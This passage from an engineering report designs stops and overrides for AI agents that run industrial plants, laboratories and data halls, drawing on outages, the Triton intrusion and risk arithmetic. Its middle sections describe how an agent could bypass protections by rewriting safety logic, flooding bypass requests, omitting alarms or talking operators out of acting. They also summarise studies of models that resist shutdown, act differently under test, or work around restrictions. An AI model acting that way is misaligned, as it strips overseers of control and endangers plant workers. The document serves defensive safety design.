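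The American criticism is fair, but it means that the manual wheel was usable only if the pilots had first made good use of the motor they were about to disconnect, and they had to get this order right with alarms sounding. A certification document for the MAX's trim system (FAA, 2022) quotes the American rule that pilots must be able to survive such failures "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". It is hard to reconcile that rule with a wheel that two pilots together could not turn.

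On Flight 302, the pilots stopped the automation but could not take over, because stopping it cut power to a motor they also needed. The same could happen at a plant where an AI agent and the operator use the same electric actuator to move a large valve. If the only way to stop the agent is to cut power to the actuator, the operator needs either a handwheel that one person can turn against full pressure or a second switch that disconnects the agent but lets the operator keep using the actuator.

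### Locked out by the failure

Shared parts in computer networks are harder to see than a motor. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about seven hours. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess spare capacity during routine maintenance disconnected all the company's data centres from one another. A bug stopped an audit tool from blocking the command. In Communications of the ACM, the security specialist Johnny Young called it alarming that this tool could be a single point of failure.

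The first fault caused a second in Facebook's own DNS servers, which translate names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. These servers stop advertising their location if they cannot reach the data centres, since this suggests that their own connection is bad. The rule is sensible when one site fails, but here every site failed at once, so all the servers stopped advertising their location. Nobody could find Facebook, even though the servers were still running.

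Facebook's engineers then found that many of their repair tools needed DNS. Their out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, was also down, and Facebook does not explain why. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and made the routers hard to modify even by hand. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* adds that the card-key system had stopped working, and Data Center Dynamics reports that employees could not get into their offices or use the company's security login.

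Facebook argued that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for routers, since an intruder who reached them could do great harm, but it is a poor trade for a door that an operator must get through to reach a stop button. A mechanical key in a sealed box near the door would keep most of the security without needing a server.

Restoring everything at once could also have put the data centres' electrical systems at risk, because power use at individual sites had fallen by tens of megawatts. Facebook's staff knew how to bring the load back gradually because they regularly practised losing a service, a data centre or a whole region. They had never practised losing the network that connected the data centres, so the drills had not prepared them for the lockout.

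AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a similar problem in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that updates DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, each in a separate location, carry out those plans.

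One copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a much newer one, which the old plan then overwrote. That other copy then ran its clean-up and deleted the old plan as obsolete. This left the service's main address with no machines behind it, and because the active plan no longer existed, none of the three copies could install another.

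AWS describes the three copies as operating "fully independently". They were in separate locations, which would have protected against a local power cut, but they all wrote to the same DNS record and ran the same clean-up rules. The outage began at 11:48 p.m., and people had to repair the record by hand.

| Time | What engineers had achieved | Minutes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 12:38 a.m. | Identified the DNS record as the source | 50 |
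| 1:15 a.m. | Repaired key internal tools that they needed for the rest of the work | 87 |
| 2:25 a.m. | Restored all the DNS information | 157 |

Some customers also had trouble signing in to the AWS management console until 1:25 a.m. A factory that ran its AI agent in that cloud and could disable it only from the console might have waited more than an hour and a half to do so. The panel switch and heartbeat timer at the heated tank avoid this delay because they work inside the local controller.

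AWS had designed its customer support site to skip a subsystem that held account information if that subsystem failed to respond. During the outage the subsystem did respond, but with invalid data, so the site kept using it and blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. A fallback triggered only by a missing signal, such as a heartbeat timer, has the same weakness at a plant, where a failing sensor can go on reporting a plausible temperature for days.

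One override did work as it should later in the outage, and it required only a simple control that still responded. Health checks kept removing working equipment from service because its network settings had not yet arrived. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy equipment returned to service. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the underlying fault was gone.

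### A stop that another program undid

In August 2016, engineers at the discussion site Reddit easily stopped their autoscaler, a program that added servers when traffic rose and removed them when it fell, but it started again without their intervention. In a talk that InfoQ published in December 2017, a Reddit engineer said the team was moving the database in which each server registered that it was healthy. They stopped the autoscaler so that it would not interfere before they began pointing the servers to the new database.

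Engineers had moved about a third of the servers to a new database when those servers shut down. A configuration program called Puppet ran every half hour and restored each machine to its specified condition. The specification included a running autoscaler, so Puppet restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old database, which no longer listed the moved servers, so it classified them as unhealthy and terminated them.

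New servers started automatically, but the ones meant to hold temporary copies of frequently used data were empty, and the main databases could not handle the extra requests. The Register (2016) reported that the site was down for more than an hour and did not run normally until three hours after the outage began.

The engineers stopped the autoscaler with a setting that it also used in normal operation and that Puppet was allowed to rewrite. The stop was not latched, so it lasted only until Puppet's next run. Because Puppet runs every half hour, a ten-minute test of such a stop, started at a random moment, has a two in three chance of passing. Puppet is certain to undo the stop during any job longer than half an hour.

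The Reddit engineer suggested a simple second safeguard, a line at the top of the autoscaler's program that made it exit immediately. Puppet could then have restarted it without causing harm. The next version would also block the removal of a large share of the servers at once, which would have limited the damage even if both stops had failed.

At an industrial site, the equivalent of Puppet might be a scheduled update, a backup server that takes over when the first stops responding, or a supervisory system that reloads its settings after a power cut. Each restores earlier settings for a good reason. An operator who turns off an AI agent through a software setting should find out which other programs can change that setting. A mechanical switch avoids this problem because no program can turn it back.

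### The key on the safety controller

A safety-instrumented system is supposed to protect a plant even when the control system has gone wrong. In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, now called Triton, that targeted its Schneider Electric Triconex controllers. The security company FireEye, which investigated the incident, made it public that December.

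The controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down the plant, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. In that respect the system failed safely, and nobody was hurt. But the intruders could now change the logic the plant relied on to prevent an explosion or a toxic release. The safety controllers shared a network path with the ordinary system because engineers programmed them from a computer that people could also reach from elsewhere. A security failure in the ordinary network could therefore spread to the safety controllers.

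Each controller had a physical key switch that blocked changes to its program in the run position and allowed them in the program position. Staff had left the key in the program position, which lets engineers change the logic without walking to the cabinet. Schneider Electric advised keeping the key in the run position except during planned changes, and raising an alarm whenever someone moves it.

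Turning the key back would have been an easy improvement, but the controller's own software reads the key's position and enforces it, much as a program reads a stop button wired to one of its inputs. The key therefore can't be relied on if that software is no longer trustworthy. In a stronger design, the key physically disconnects the cable that carries changes. The NRC also accepts devices whose hardware allows data to leave a safety system but not to enter it.

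The heated tank's stop button would still work during such an intrusion, because it cuts the solenoid's current whatever the safety logic does. But the operator has to notice the danger to press it, so the separate gauge must not take its reading from the safety controller.

### What a shared part does to the numbers

A rough calculation shows how much a shared part can matter. Suppose a plant faces a dangerous demand, a situation in which something must stop the process, 0.1 times a year. An automatic trip fails one time in 100, and a manual stop fails one time in 10. If these failures are independent, harm follows

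0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years.

Suppose that in 5 percent of cases, the fault that caused the demand also disables both protections. At the tank, one pressure transmitter might feed the AI agent, the trip and the operator's screen. If it sticks at a low reading, the agent keeps heating, the trip doesn't activate, and the operator sees a normal pressure and doesn't press the button, even though it works.

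Let s be the share of demands with such a fault, a the chance that the automatic trip fails in the other cases, and m the same chance for the manual stop. The yearly rate of harm is

0.1 × [s + (1 − s) × a × m] = 0.1 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001] = 0.0051.

That is about 50 times the first result. Improving the button reduces only m, so it does not change s, which is a separate term in the brackets.

| Arrangement | Harm per year | About once in |
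|---|---|---|
| No shared fault | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Shared fault in 5% of demands disables both protections | 0.0051 | 200 years |
| The same, with a manual stop that otherwise never fails | 0.0050 | 200 years |
| Shared fault in 1% of demands disables both | 0.0011 | 900 years |
| Shared fault in 5% of demands disables the trip but not the manual stop | 0.0006 | 1,700 years |

A perfect button lowers the risk by about 2 percent. Giving the operator a separate gauge, so that the same fault no longer defeats the manual stop, lowers it by nearly 90 percent, even though the operator still fails one time in ten. A better button helps much only after that change, when reducing the operator's failures to one time in 20 would halve the remaining risk.

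The 5 percent is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the plant. Even a shared fault in one demand in 1,000 would double the original risk. Operating experience at one site will not establish the figure, because with one demand every ten years, a shared fault in 5 percent of demands would appear about once in 200 years.

Nuclear operators have pooled their experience for this reason. *Recent Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Johanson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database from ten countries that together operate 281 reactors. By March 2022 it held 2,068 events in which one cause had damaged or weakened several similar components, such as pumps or valves. In 160 of them, all the redundant components failed together. These counts show that complete failures happen in an industry that works hard to prevent them, but we cannot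 derive the 5 percent from them, because the database leaves out ordinary single failures and mostly compares components of the same kind.

Chatri and colleagues also report that human action in operation or design seems to be the most common cause of complete failures, and that manufacturing defects are less important. More expensive components would not prevent most of these failures. Digital control equipment accounts for only four events so far, two of them complete failures, which is too few to compare it with pumps or valves.

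### Finding the shared part before it matters

The most direct way to find parts that an override shares with the controller is to start at the final element and trace everything the override and the person using it need. The NRC lists communications, networks, controllers, power supplies and combined display and control stations among the resources that digital systems may share. Engineers can begin with a drawing, but they should then switch parts off and see what else stops working.

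| What to trace | How to test it | What might turn up at the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Switch off each supply in turn | The pressure gauge and the control screen go dark together |
| Network | Disconnect the site from the internet, then the plant network from the offices | The telephone for calling the steam supplier stops working |
| Credentials | Take the login server out of service | The local panel asks for a password that it cannot check |
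| Displays | Give the controller a false but plausible reading | The "separate" gauge shows the same false value |
| Doors | Try to reach the valve with the card system off | The handwheel is behind a locked door |
| Other programs | Leave the AI switched off for longer than the longest scheduled task | A nightly update turns it back on |
| Physical effort | Turn the handwheel at the highest working pressure | One person cannot move it |

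Each test should be long enough and hard enough to resemble the emergency. A ten-minute test would probably have missed Reddit's half-hourly restart, and a hand wheel that turned easily on a parked 737 could need much more force at high speed. It is also worth disconnecting two services at once. Facebook's engineers might have coped with losing either their normal network or their emergency one, but they lost both.

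The stop needs to be tested while the controller is commanding the opposite action. If a technician presses the tank's stop button while the process is shut down, the steam valve is already closed, so even a disconnected button would pass the test.

Testing with the plant running is better but still not enough, because a button wired to one of the controller's inputs will close the valve as long as the program is working. The test has to prevent the program from closing the valve. An engineer can do this by forcing the controller's output on. Forcing is a standard maintenance function that holds an output in one state whatever the program calculates.

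For the tank, the test could go like this:

1. Close a hand valve upstream, so that no steam can enter, and post a person beside the steam valve.
2. Force the controller's output to "open" and confirm at the valve that it has opened.
3. Press the stop button and time how long the valve takes to shut. If it stays open, the command passes through the program or the button is in the wrong part of the circuit.
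4. Keep the button pressed while the controller restarts and the AI agent reconnects. The valve should not move.
5. Force the output on again if the restart cleared it, then release the button without resetting the stop. The valve should still not move.
6. Remove the force, have a second person confirm that it is gone, and only then reopen the steam.

The last step matters because a force left on by mistake would prevent the controller from closing the valve. The person at the valve should check its position by eye, since a screen may show the commanded position instead of the real one. If the tank has a separate safety-instrumented system, engineers should repeat the test with that system's output held on, because the button must also work if the safety logic fails.

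These tests detect shared wiring, power and passwords fairly reliably. They are much less likely to detect a rare combination of inputs like the one on Flight 72, which appeared once in 28 million flight hours, far longer than any test programme will run. Connecting the stop downstream of the software protects better against such faults, because the combination has no effect there.

A passed test also goes out of date. NRC staff note that digital modifications can join functions that used to run on separate equipment, and connecting an AI agent is one such modification. Engineers should repeat the tracing whenever someone adds a network link, moves a login service to the cloud or replaces a gauge with a screen. Repeating it regularly is useful even if nobody remembers a change. Chatri and colleagues describe 172 shared-cause problems with motor-driven valves. About 17 percent had stayed hidden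 for more than half a year, possibly because the valves were tested too rarely or for the wrong thing.

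## Whether an AI agent differs from a faulty controller

None of the overrides in the last section failed because a machine worked against its operators. Some engineers argue that AI agents change nothing, because plants already have protections against controllers that give wrong commands. Others reply that a faulty controller sends wrong commands only to its own equipment, whereas an agent may also be able to change the protections, the alarms and the information people rely on.

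The answer depends partly on the kind of agent. The controllers at ENEOS and Fadhili run defined parts of a process and can send only a few kinds of command, so they resemble conventional controllers. Most of the disagreement is about agents built on language models, which may hold accounts on several systems and can write program code, messages and permit applications.

### The case that nothing new is needed

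Safety engineers do not assume that the controller will be right. The controller's command does not appear in the heated tank's trip equation, S = B × T, so the result is the same whether the command came from a programming error, an intruder or an AI agent. No controller can do more than open the steam valve fully, so a trip that acts in time when the valve is stuck fully open will also act in time when an agent opens it.

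Koelemij (2026) puts this in general terms in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. Process safety engineers assume that operators, sensors and software can all be wrong, and check whether the resulting disturbance can push the process outside its safe limits. A runaway reaction does the same damage whatever started it. Koelemij, a consultant with 45 years in process automation, adds that most safeguards on AI models are meant to influence the model's behaviour, while process engineers prefer to remove the hazard or add an independent protection. For example, a narrower steam pipe that halved the tank's heating rate would give the operator twice as long to respond, however the agent behaved.

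The argument is right about the circuit, but it leaves out how often the circuit has to act. In the earlier examples, the tank's pressure reached the trip point about once in ten years, and the automatic trip failed 1.5 percent of the time. Without an operator at the button, an accident would happen about once in 670 years. An agent that saves steam by holding the tank close to its limit might bring the pressure to the trip point once a year. Accidents would then happen about once in 67 years, even with the same trip.

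An agent can also create several emergencies at once. Engineers usually size shared equipment assuming that unrelated failures will not coincide. Suppose four tanks vent into one relief pipe large enough for two. Four separate controllers would hardly ever fail together, but a single agent controlling all four tanks could overheat them in the same ten minutes. Existing methods can handle this if the hazard study treats the agent as one cause that affects everything it controls.

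### Ways around a protection

Koelemij's argument is conditional on independent safeguards staying outside the authority of AI, which should not be able to change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. A faulty temperature controller normally cannot do these things, but an agent may be able to if its accounts allow it.

An agent can do the most with engineering access, which is permission to load new programs into controllers. It might have this access because staff use the agent to write control code. The IEC 62443 standards on industrial security limit users to the access they need, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. Much of this work focuses on keeping intruders out, but the agent uses an account that the site issued, so every login looks legitimate. The simplest remedy is to give no agent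 an account on the safety system and to use a key-operated switch that physically disconnects the cable used for program changes.

Plants control the rewriting of logic through a procedure called management of change. Someone describes the change, other people assess its effects, and a named person approves it before anyone installs it. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 includes requirements for organisations that modify safety software and for the tools they use to configure it, according to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a page from the British standards body BSI. The procedure is less reliable for the AI itself, because a supplier can update a model overnight with no visible change at the plant. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, advises companies to treat deploying AI as a change and assess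 its hazards. Companies should do the same for each later update.

Small adjustments can also bypass the procedure, since operators change setpoints all day without a permit. Koelemij warns that a manipulated AI system could make a series of changes that are each plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. Fixed limits in the local controller solve part of this problem, but they do not block bad combinations that nobody thought to forbid, which were also a difficulty in Google's cooling trials.

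ISA-18.2, an American standard on alarm systems, has rules for "shelving", in which an operator temporarily suppresses a nuisance alarm and the system keeps a record. These rules leave a gap when an agent summarizes alarms. An agent that condensed the thousand alarms on Viking Sky into ten clear messages would have been very useful to the crew. But if it had left out the one that mattered, there would be no record of the omission, because nobody had shelved the alarm. A few critical alarms should therefore have their own lamps and wiring, separate from any summary.

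An agent could also draft requests to bypass a protection. The permit rules would still apply and a person would still have to sign, but those rules work best when requests are rare. Suppose a site handles 50 requests a year, one of them unsafe, and the manager catches nine unsafe requests in ten. The site then approves an unsafe bypass about once in ten years. Now suppose the agent makes requests so easy that the site receives 2,000 a year, 40 of them unsafe. If the hurried manager catches only seven in ten of the unsafe ones, the site approves 12 unsafe bypasses a year. Shah recommends manageable workloads for reviewers and evidence for whatever an agent flags. Limiting how many bypasses can be in force at once would help more, because the limit does not depend on anyone's attention.

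The agent may also influence what operators see. NRC reviewers look for control-room displays that are independent of the digital system, so that operators can detect false numbers on a screen. At an ordinary plant, the designer often decides whether to include a separate gauge. Even with a good gauge, an operator who reads 92 °C may leave the steam on because the agent has convincingly described the reading as a known sensor fault. No rule about displays covers this well, so the written procedure should tell the operator to act on the gauge first and discuss the cause afterwards.

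Of the ways around an override, restarting stopped equipment is the best guarded against when the stop is physical. Latched buttons, separate manual resets and maintenance padlocks all keep a machine off until a person acts. Safeguards are much weaker when staff have stopped the agent itself. Another program may restart it, as happened with Reddit's autoscaler, or a second copy may take over its work. The tank's panel switch avoids both problems because the local controller then rejects targets from any copy of the agent.

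Most of these procedures date from a time when only people could request changes, and people make requests slowly. It is unknown how often agents would take such routes in a plant. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported in October that in most of the cases it described, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Those cases did not involve industrial equipment, but a process engineer would also have removed the access rather than wait for better behaviour.

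### Why failure rates fit poorly

Earlier sections gave each protection a probability of failure on demand. These probabilities work best for random failures, such as relays that stick after years of wear, because engineers can count how many parts in a large group fail. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a programming error, and only a change to the design or procedures removes it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) notes that safety engineers shifted their attention to systematic failures as software took over more safety functions.

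Failure-rate methods therefore never suited ordinary software well either. Engineers instead rely on writing down what the program must do, testing it against that description and controlling every later change. This is harder with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data and often nobody has written a full description of what it should do. ISO/IEC adds that if a model keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what the engineers tested.

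The rate at which an AI agent stops when told to is the simplest thing to measure, but even that is not stable. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals to stop varied with the model, the task and the wording of the request. One model refused 0.9 percent of the time on one set of software tasks and 11.7 percent on another. The first rate alone would put the model's response to a stop request within the range for safety integrity level 2, but the second would not meet even level 1. Neither rate predicts what the model would do when controlling a heated tank.

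Updates also make an agent harder to test. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails to stop in fewer than one in 100 attempts, a plant needs 299 successful trials in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. At 50 realistic trials a week, this takes six weeks. If the supplier updates the model every eight weeks, the result applies for only about two weeks before the next update. A plant can ask for a fixed version, and a narrow controller that engineers freeze before installation behaves much like ordinary software in this respect. But even a fixed language model can respond differently when its instructions, its tools or the messages it has received during the shift change.

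Engineers can run thousands of simulated trials. It is harder to make the trials resemble the emergency and to ensure that the agent behaves in them as it would at the plant. Biyani and colleagues note that models can act differently when they detect a test. A relay cannot do this, which is one reason engineers trust relay tests.

Extra copies of an agent add less protection than they seem to. Suppose one copy proposes changes to the tank and another reviews them. If each makes a dangerous mistake one time in 100 and the reviewer shares 30 percent of the first copy's mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is

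0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003,

or about one time in 330, against one in 10,000 for independent mistakes. A reviewer from another developer may help less than its brand suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

The same correlation can also occur across sites. If one model runs pumps for 50 utilities and an update makes it worse, all 50 may need their manual crews in the same week. An emergency staffing contract shared by all 50 would not be enough.

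Engineers can do without a failure rate for the agent by assuming that it will fail. They can still estimate failure rates for the trip, the button and the valve, and the plant must be safe enough with those protections alone. This works only if the agent cannot affect those rates. It also requires an estimate of how often the agent will trigger the trip, which a site can get by counting trips and near-trips before and after installation.

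### Standards and regulators in late 2026

Standards bodies have done more work on AI inside safety functions than on AI agents that operate beside them. ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report provides information but sets no requirements. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. ISO and IEC are now preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements.

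According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, the first part of TS 22440 covers AI within a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The heated tank is an example of the last of these. Part 3, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April, according to ISO/IEC. As BSI describes it, the series will address deliberate interference only through general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

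IEC 61508, the basic standard behind the safety integrity levels, is also close to a new edition, the first since 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) records that voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition sorts software into three technology classes, an idea from the 2024 report. The table shows how a 2025 draft of Part 1, which BSI published for comment, treats each class, though the final wording may differ.

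| Class | What it means | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can meet existing safety standards | IEC 61508 applies |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but known methods can fill the gap | IEC 61508 applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | Nobody has identified methods that would be enough | The scope includes the hardware that runs the software but does not list the software |

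A large language model would probably fall into class III for most safety functions, which is consistent with the security agencies' advice against letting such models make safety decisions. But the classes cover only software that performs a safety function, not an agent that runs the ordinary controls and can also reach the safety system.

The new edition's treatment of security is the part most relevant to that problem. The draft requires the hazard analysis to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" and leaves the detailed protective measures to security standards. An agent that raises a trip setting to save steam is not malevolent, but it may well be unauthorised, so the wording is broad enough to include it. A hazard study will cover it only if someone on the team raises it.

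Nuclear regulators have so far published more principles and plans than rules for AI. The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan distinguishes levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI that informs or supports human decisions, to a machine that decides without human intervention. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers to build on established safety engineering and to take more care as the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy increase. Neither document removes the NRC's expectations for independent manual controls or its staff's doubts about testing complex digital systems.

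### Training models to accept a stop

AI developers' own answer is to train models not to resist being stopped. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduces the document that the company uses in training its general-access models. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

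With this training, an agent could help in ways that a button, wire or relay cannot. A cooperative agent can finish a half-completed transfer, list the commands still waiting in a queue and leave stopped equipment alone. It might also decline to draft an unjustified bypass request, or mention an alarm that its summary would otherwise have omitted. A plant that uses language-model agents therefore has good reason to prefer models with this training.

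Published tests of whether AI models accept a stop have had mixed results. Schlatter (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reported that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* found that instructions to allow shutdown made a robot's AI resist less often in simulated trials but did not eliminate resistance. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used one of Palisade's earlier test setups and found that a model stopped resisting once its instructions gave shutdown priority.

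Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the model had misunderstood which goal took priority and was not trying to preserve itself. This distinction matters to developers, because a misunderstanding is probably easier to correct, but it matters less to the operator at the panel, who has to shut off the steam either way.

Nobody can yet turn this training into a probability of failure on demand. A constitution or code of conduct describes the behavior the developer wants, and the tests show that actual behavior depends heavily on the model and the situation. Anthropic's constitution puts oversight first because imperfect training may have left current models with mistaken views or flawed values. A model's willingness to accept a stop comes from the same training, so it may also be flawed, possibly in the models that most need stopping.

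A model also has to decide whether a request to stop is genuine. When Biyani and colleagues gave models no means of checking this, the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with a forged one. At a plant, a false message could halt the agent during a cold night. The tank's stop button does not have this problem, because a person has to press it at the panel.

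An agent that always obeyed stop requests would barely lower the risk at the tank, because most of the remaining risk came from the valve and the operator. The valve could still jam, and the operator could still miss the danger and never send a stop request. Training an agent to accept stop requests is more useful where the agent can reach many systems and no single hardwired override stops all of them.

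### What would settle the question

Engineers can mostly answer this question for a single facility by inspecting it. They list everything the agent can write to, whether directly or through other programs or people who follow its advice. Then they check whether writing to any of these could change the stop circuit, the trip, the alarms or the readings that the operator depends on. If not, they can design the stop as if the agent were a faulty controller. The tank's agent, which can write one target temperature to one memory location, passes this check as long as the operator has a separate gauge, but it would fail if it had an engineering account.

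If the agent must keep some access, engineers can run it on a simulator with the same permissions and give it a target that the trip prevents it from reaching. A single run in which the agent changes a protection shows that it differs from a faulty controller. Many runs without such a change are weaker evidence that it does not differ, for the reasons given above.

Finding out whether AI agents in general differ from faulty controllers would require operating records that nobody has yet published. Plants with agents could log every trip, every command that the limits rejected and every attempt to reset stopped equipment, then pool the results as nuclear operators do for common-cause failures. If 100 plants ran for a year and no agent changed a protection, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the rate of such changes was below about 3 per 100 plant-years, or once in 33 years at each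 plant. That limit is too weak for a serious hazard, and it assumes that the plants and agents are similar enough to compare.

A developer could provide better evidence by predicting how often its agent will refuse a stop command at a plant it has never run, and having independent testers compare the prediction with the plant's records. If such predictions held at several plants and through several updates, engineers could begin to include the agent's training to accept stop commands in their risk calculations. They might start by crediting it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, the limit that IEC 61511 sets for ordinary control systems.

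## Override designs for a laboratory, a data hall and a chemical reactor

The three designs below are illustrations with imaginary equipment and round numbers, so a real site would need its own hazard study and measurements. In all three, an AI agent directs the equipment during normal operation. Each design covers the hazard, safe state, time available, final element, signal path, reset, bypass rule and test, in that order.

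### A robotic synthesis cell

An agent chooses experiments for an enclosed laboratory cell. A robot arm moves vials, and a syringe pump doses a reagent into half a kilogram of flammable solvent, where it reacts and gives off heat. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review, lists toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in automated chemistry, but adds that the small quantities limit most incidents. The robot could also hit someone who reaches into the cell. *PREVENT* (2025) warns that laboratory robots can drop a vial or misjudge a rack without anyone noticing, and that their usual distance and force sensors do not detect small spills. A mobile robot should park well away from the solvent, because its lithium battery could make a fire worse, as *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out.

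The stop halts the robot, the dosing and any heating, but stirring, cooling and extraction keep running. Without stirring, reagent can collect in a layer and react all at once when someone restarts the stirrer. Without extraction, solvent vapour builds up. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) similarly defines a walking robot's safe state as standing still with the power on, because the robot would collapse without power.

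Equipment that keeps running can also ignite vapour. Lundteigen describes isolating ignition sources as an important function of an emergency shutdown, so the stirrer motor, coolant pump and fan in this cell must be explosion-protected or stand outside it. On the offshore platforms Lundteigen describes, the fire and gas system stops ventilation and closes the dampers in a confirmed fire. The cell therefore needs a separate fire signal that can stop the extraction, because the stop button leaves it running.

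People have almost no time to stop the robot by hand, so the button is only a backup, as it is for the humanoid robot. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place machine guards, assumes that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres a second. If the arm takes half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres, so a light curtain has to detect them at least that far away.

For the reaction, a limit on quantity can remove the deadline altogether. The contents of the flask need about 1 kJ to warm by 1 °C. If the reaction releases 100 kJ per mole and the syringe holds 0.2 moles, then with no cooling at all the temperature can rise by at most

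0.2 × 100 ÷ 1 = 20 °C.

A batch that starts at 40 °C would reach 60 °C, which is below the solvent's boiling point of 65 °C. The agent could defeat the limit by having the robot refill the syringe, so the refill station is out of the robot's reach. For a reaction whose heat output nobody has measured, the technician loads a tenth as much, which keeps the rise to 20 °C even if the reaction releases 1,000 kJ per mole. The calculation does not cover reactions that produce gas, so the flask also needs an open vent into the extraction system.

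An automatic cut-off stops the dosing at 50 °C, because there may be nobody in the room. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign on a real measuring instrument in which the agent once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher.

The final elements are the robot's drive power, the supply to the dosing pump, a spring-closed valve in the dosing line and the heater's contactor. The stop button and the temperature cut-off act on them through relays, on a circuit separate from the one that supplies the stirrer, coolant pump and fan. In 1989, a specification in *Application of robotics In the clinical laboratory* already required an emergency stop that was fail-safe and "not software dependent". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) extends this requirement to AI, arguing that even the most capable planner should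 be physically unable to override an interlock.

Current autonomous laboratories often have software stops as well. Liu and colleagues built one that overrides the agent's other permissions and stays on until a person releases it, but they did not use it during physical operation. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow-chemistry laboratory connected to an agent, where a remote stop lets the run in progress finish. This saves the experiment but would not help someone whose sleeve is caught in the arm.

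Software can still prevent many situations in which people would need the stop. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes simulating each operation and checking it against fixed limits before any hardware moves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) adds a check that rejects dangerous combinations of reagents. These checks should cover the whole plan, since steps that are harmless alone can be dangerous in sequence. They also depend on the quality of their chemical data, which is a weakness in a laboratory meant to try new reactions.

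Before resetting the cell, a person looks inside for dropped or misplaced vials and confirms that the stirrer is turning. Möller and colleagues require a technician to certify the vial layout at the robot's own computer before chemistry can begin, and the same rule makes sense for a restart too.

The bypass rule comes from *The FLARE Facility* (2026), which describes a plasma research machine with a trapped-key interlock. In such a system, one key enables the power and opens the door, and the lock holds the key until the power is off, so nobody can open the door while the machine is live. FLARE's designers also left out the usual emergency key behind glass to prevent its use to defeat the sequence. In the synthesis cell, staff can test the temperature cut-off with plain water in the syringe, so the cut-off needs no bypass either.

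For the test, the robot carries its heaviest load at full speed while the pump doses water. A technician presses the button, measures how far the arm travels before it stops, and checks that the stirrer, coolant pump and fan are still running. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends validated stop functions and documented limits for any laboratory that runs unattended.

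### A liquid-cooled data hall

In this data hall, an agent sets the temperature and flow of the water that cools racks of AI chips. The main hazard is losing cooling while the chips are working. Fire and electric shock need a different action.

Consider one loop that holds 100 kg of water and receives 100 kW of heat. Warming 1 kg of water by 1 °C takes 4,186 joules. If heat removal stops completely, the water warms at

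100,000 ÷ (100 × 4,186) = 0.24 °C a second,

and a margin of 20 °C lasts about 84 seconds.

The calculation assumes that heat removal stops at once, which Wild points out is realistic for a power failure. It also assumes a steady load, but AI chips can reach full power within seconds, so an operator who sees a half-loaded hall and expects 168 seconds may have less time. The calculation leaves out the metal in the pipes and racks. Another 100 kg of steel would extend the 84 seconds to about 94.

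The most important assumption is that the water keeps moving. If the pumps stop, each chip can heat only its own cold plate, the metal block that carries water across the chip. A 1 kW chip on a plate with half a kilogram of copper and 50 grams of water would warm by about 2.5 °C a second and use up the 20 °C margin in 8 seconds. The pumps therefore need backup power as much as the computers do.

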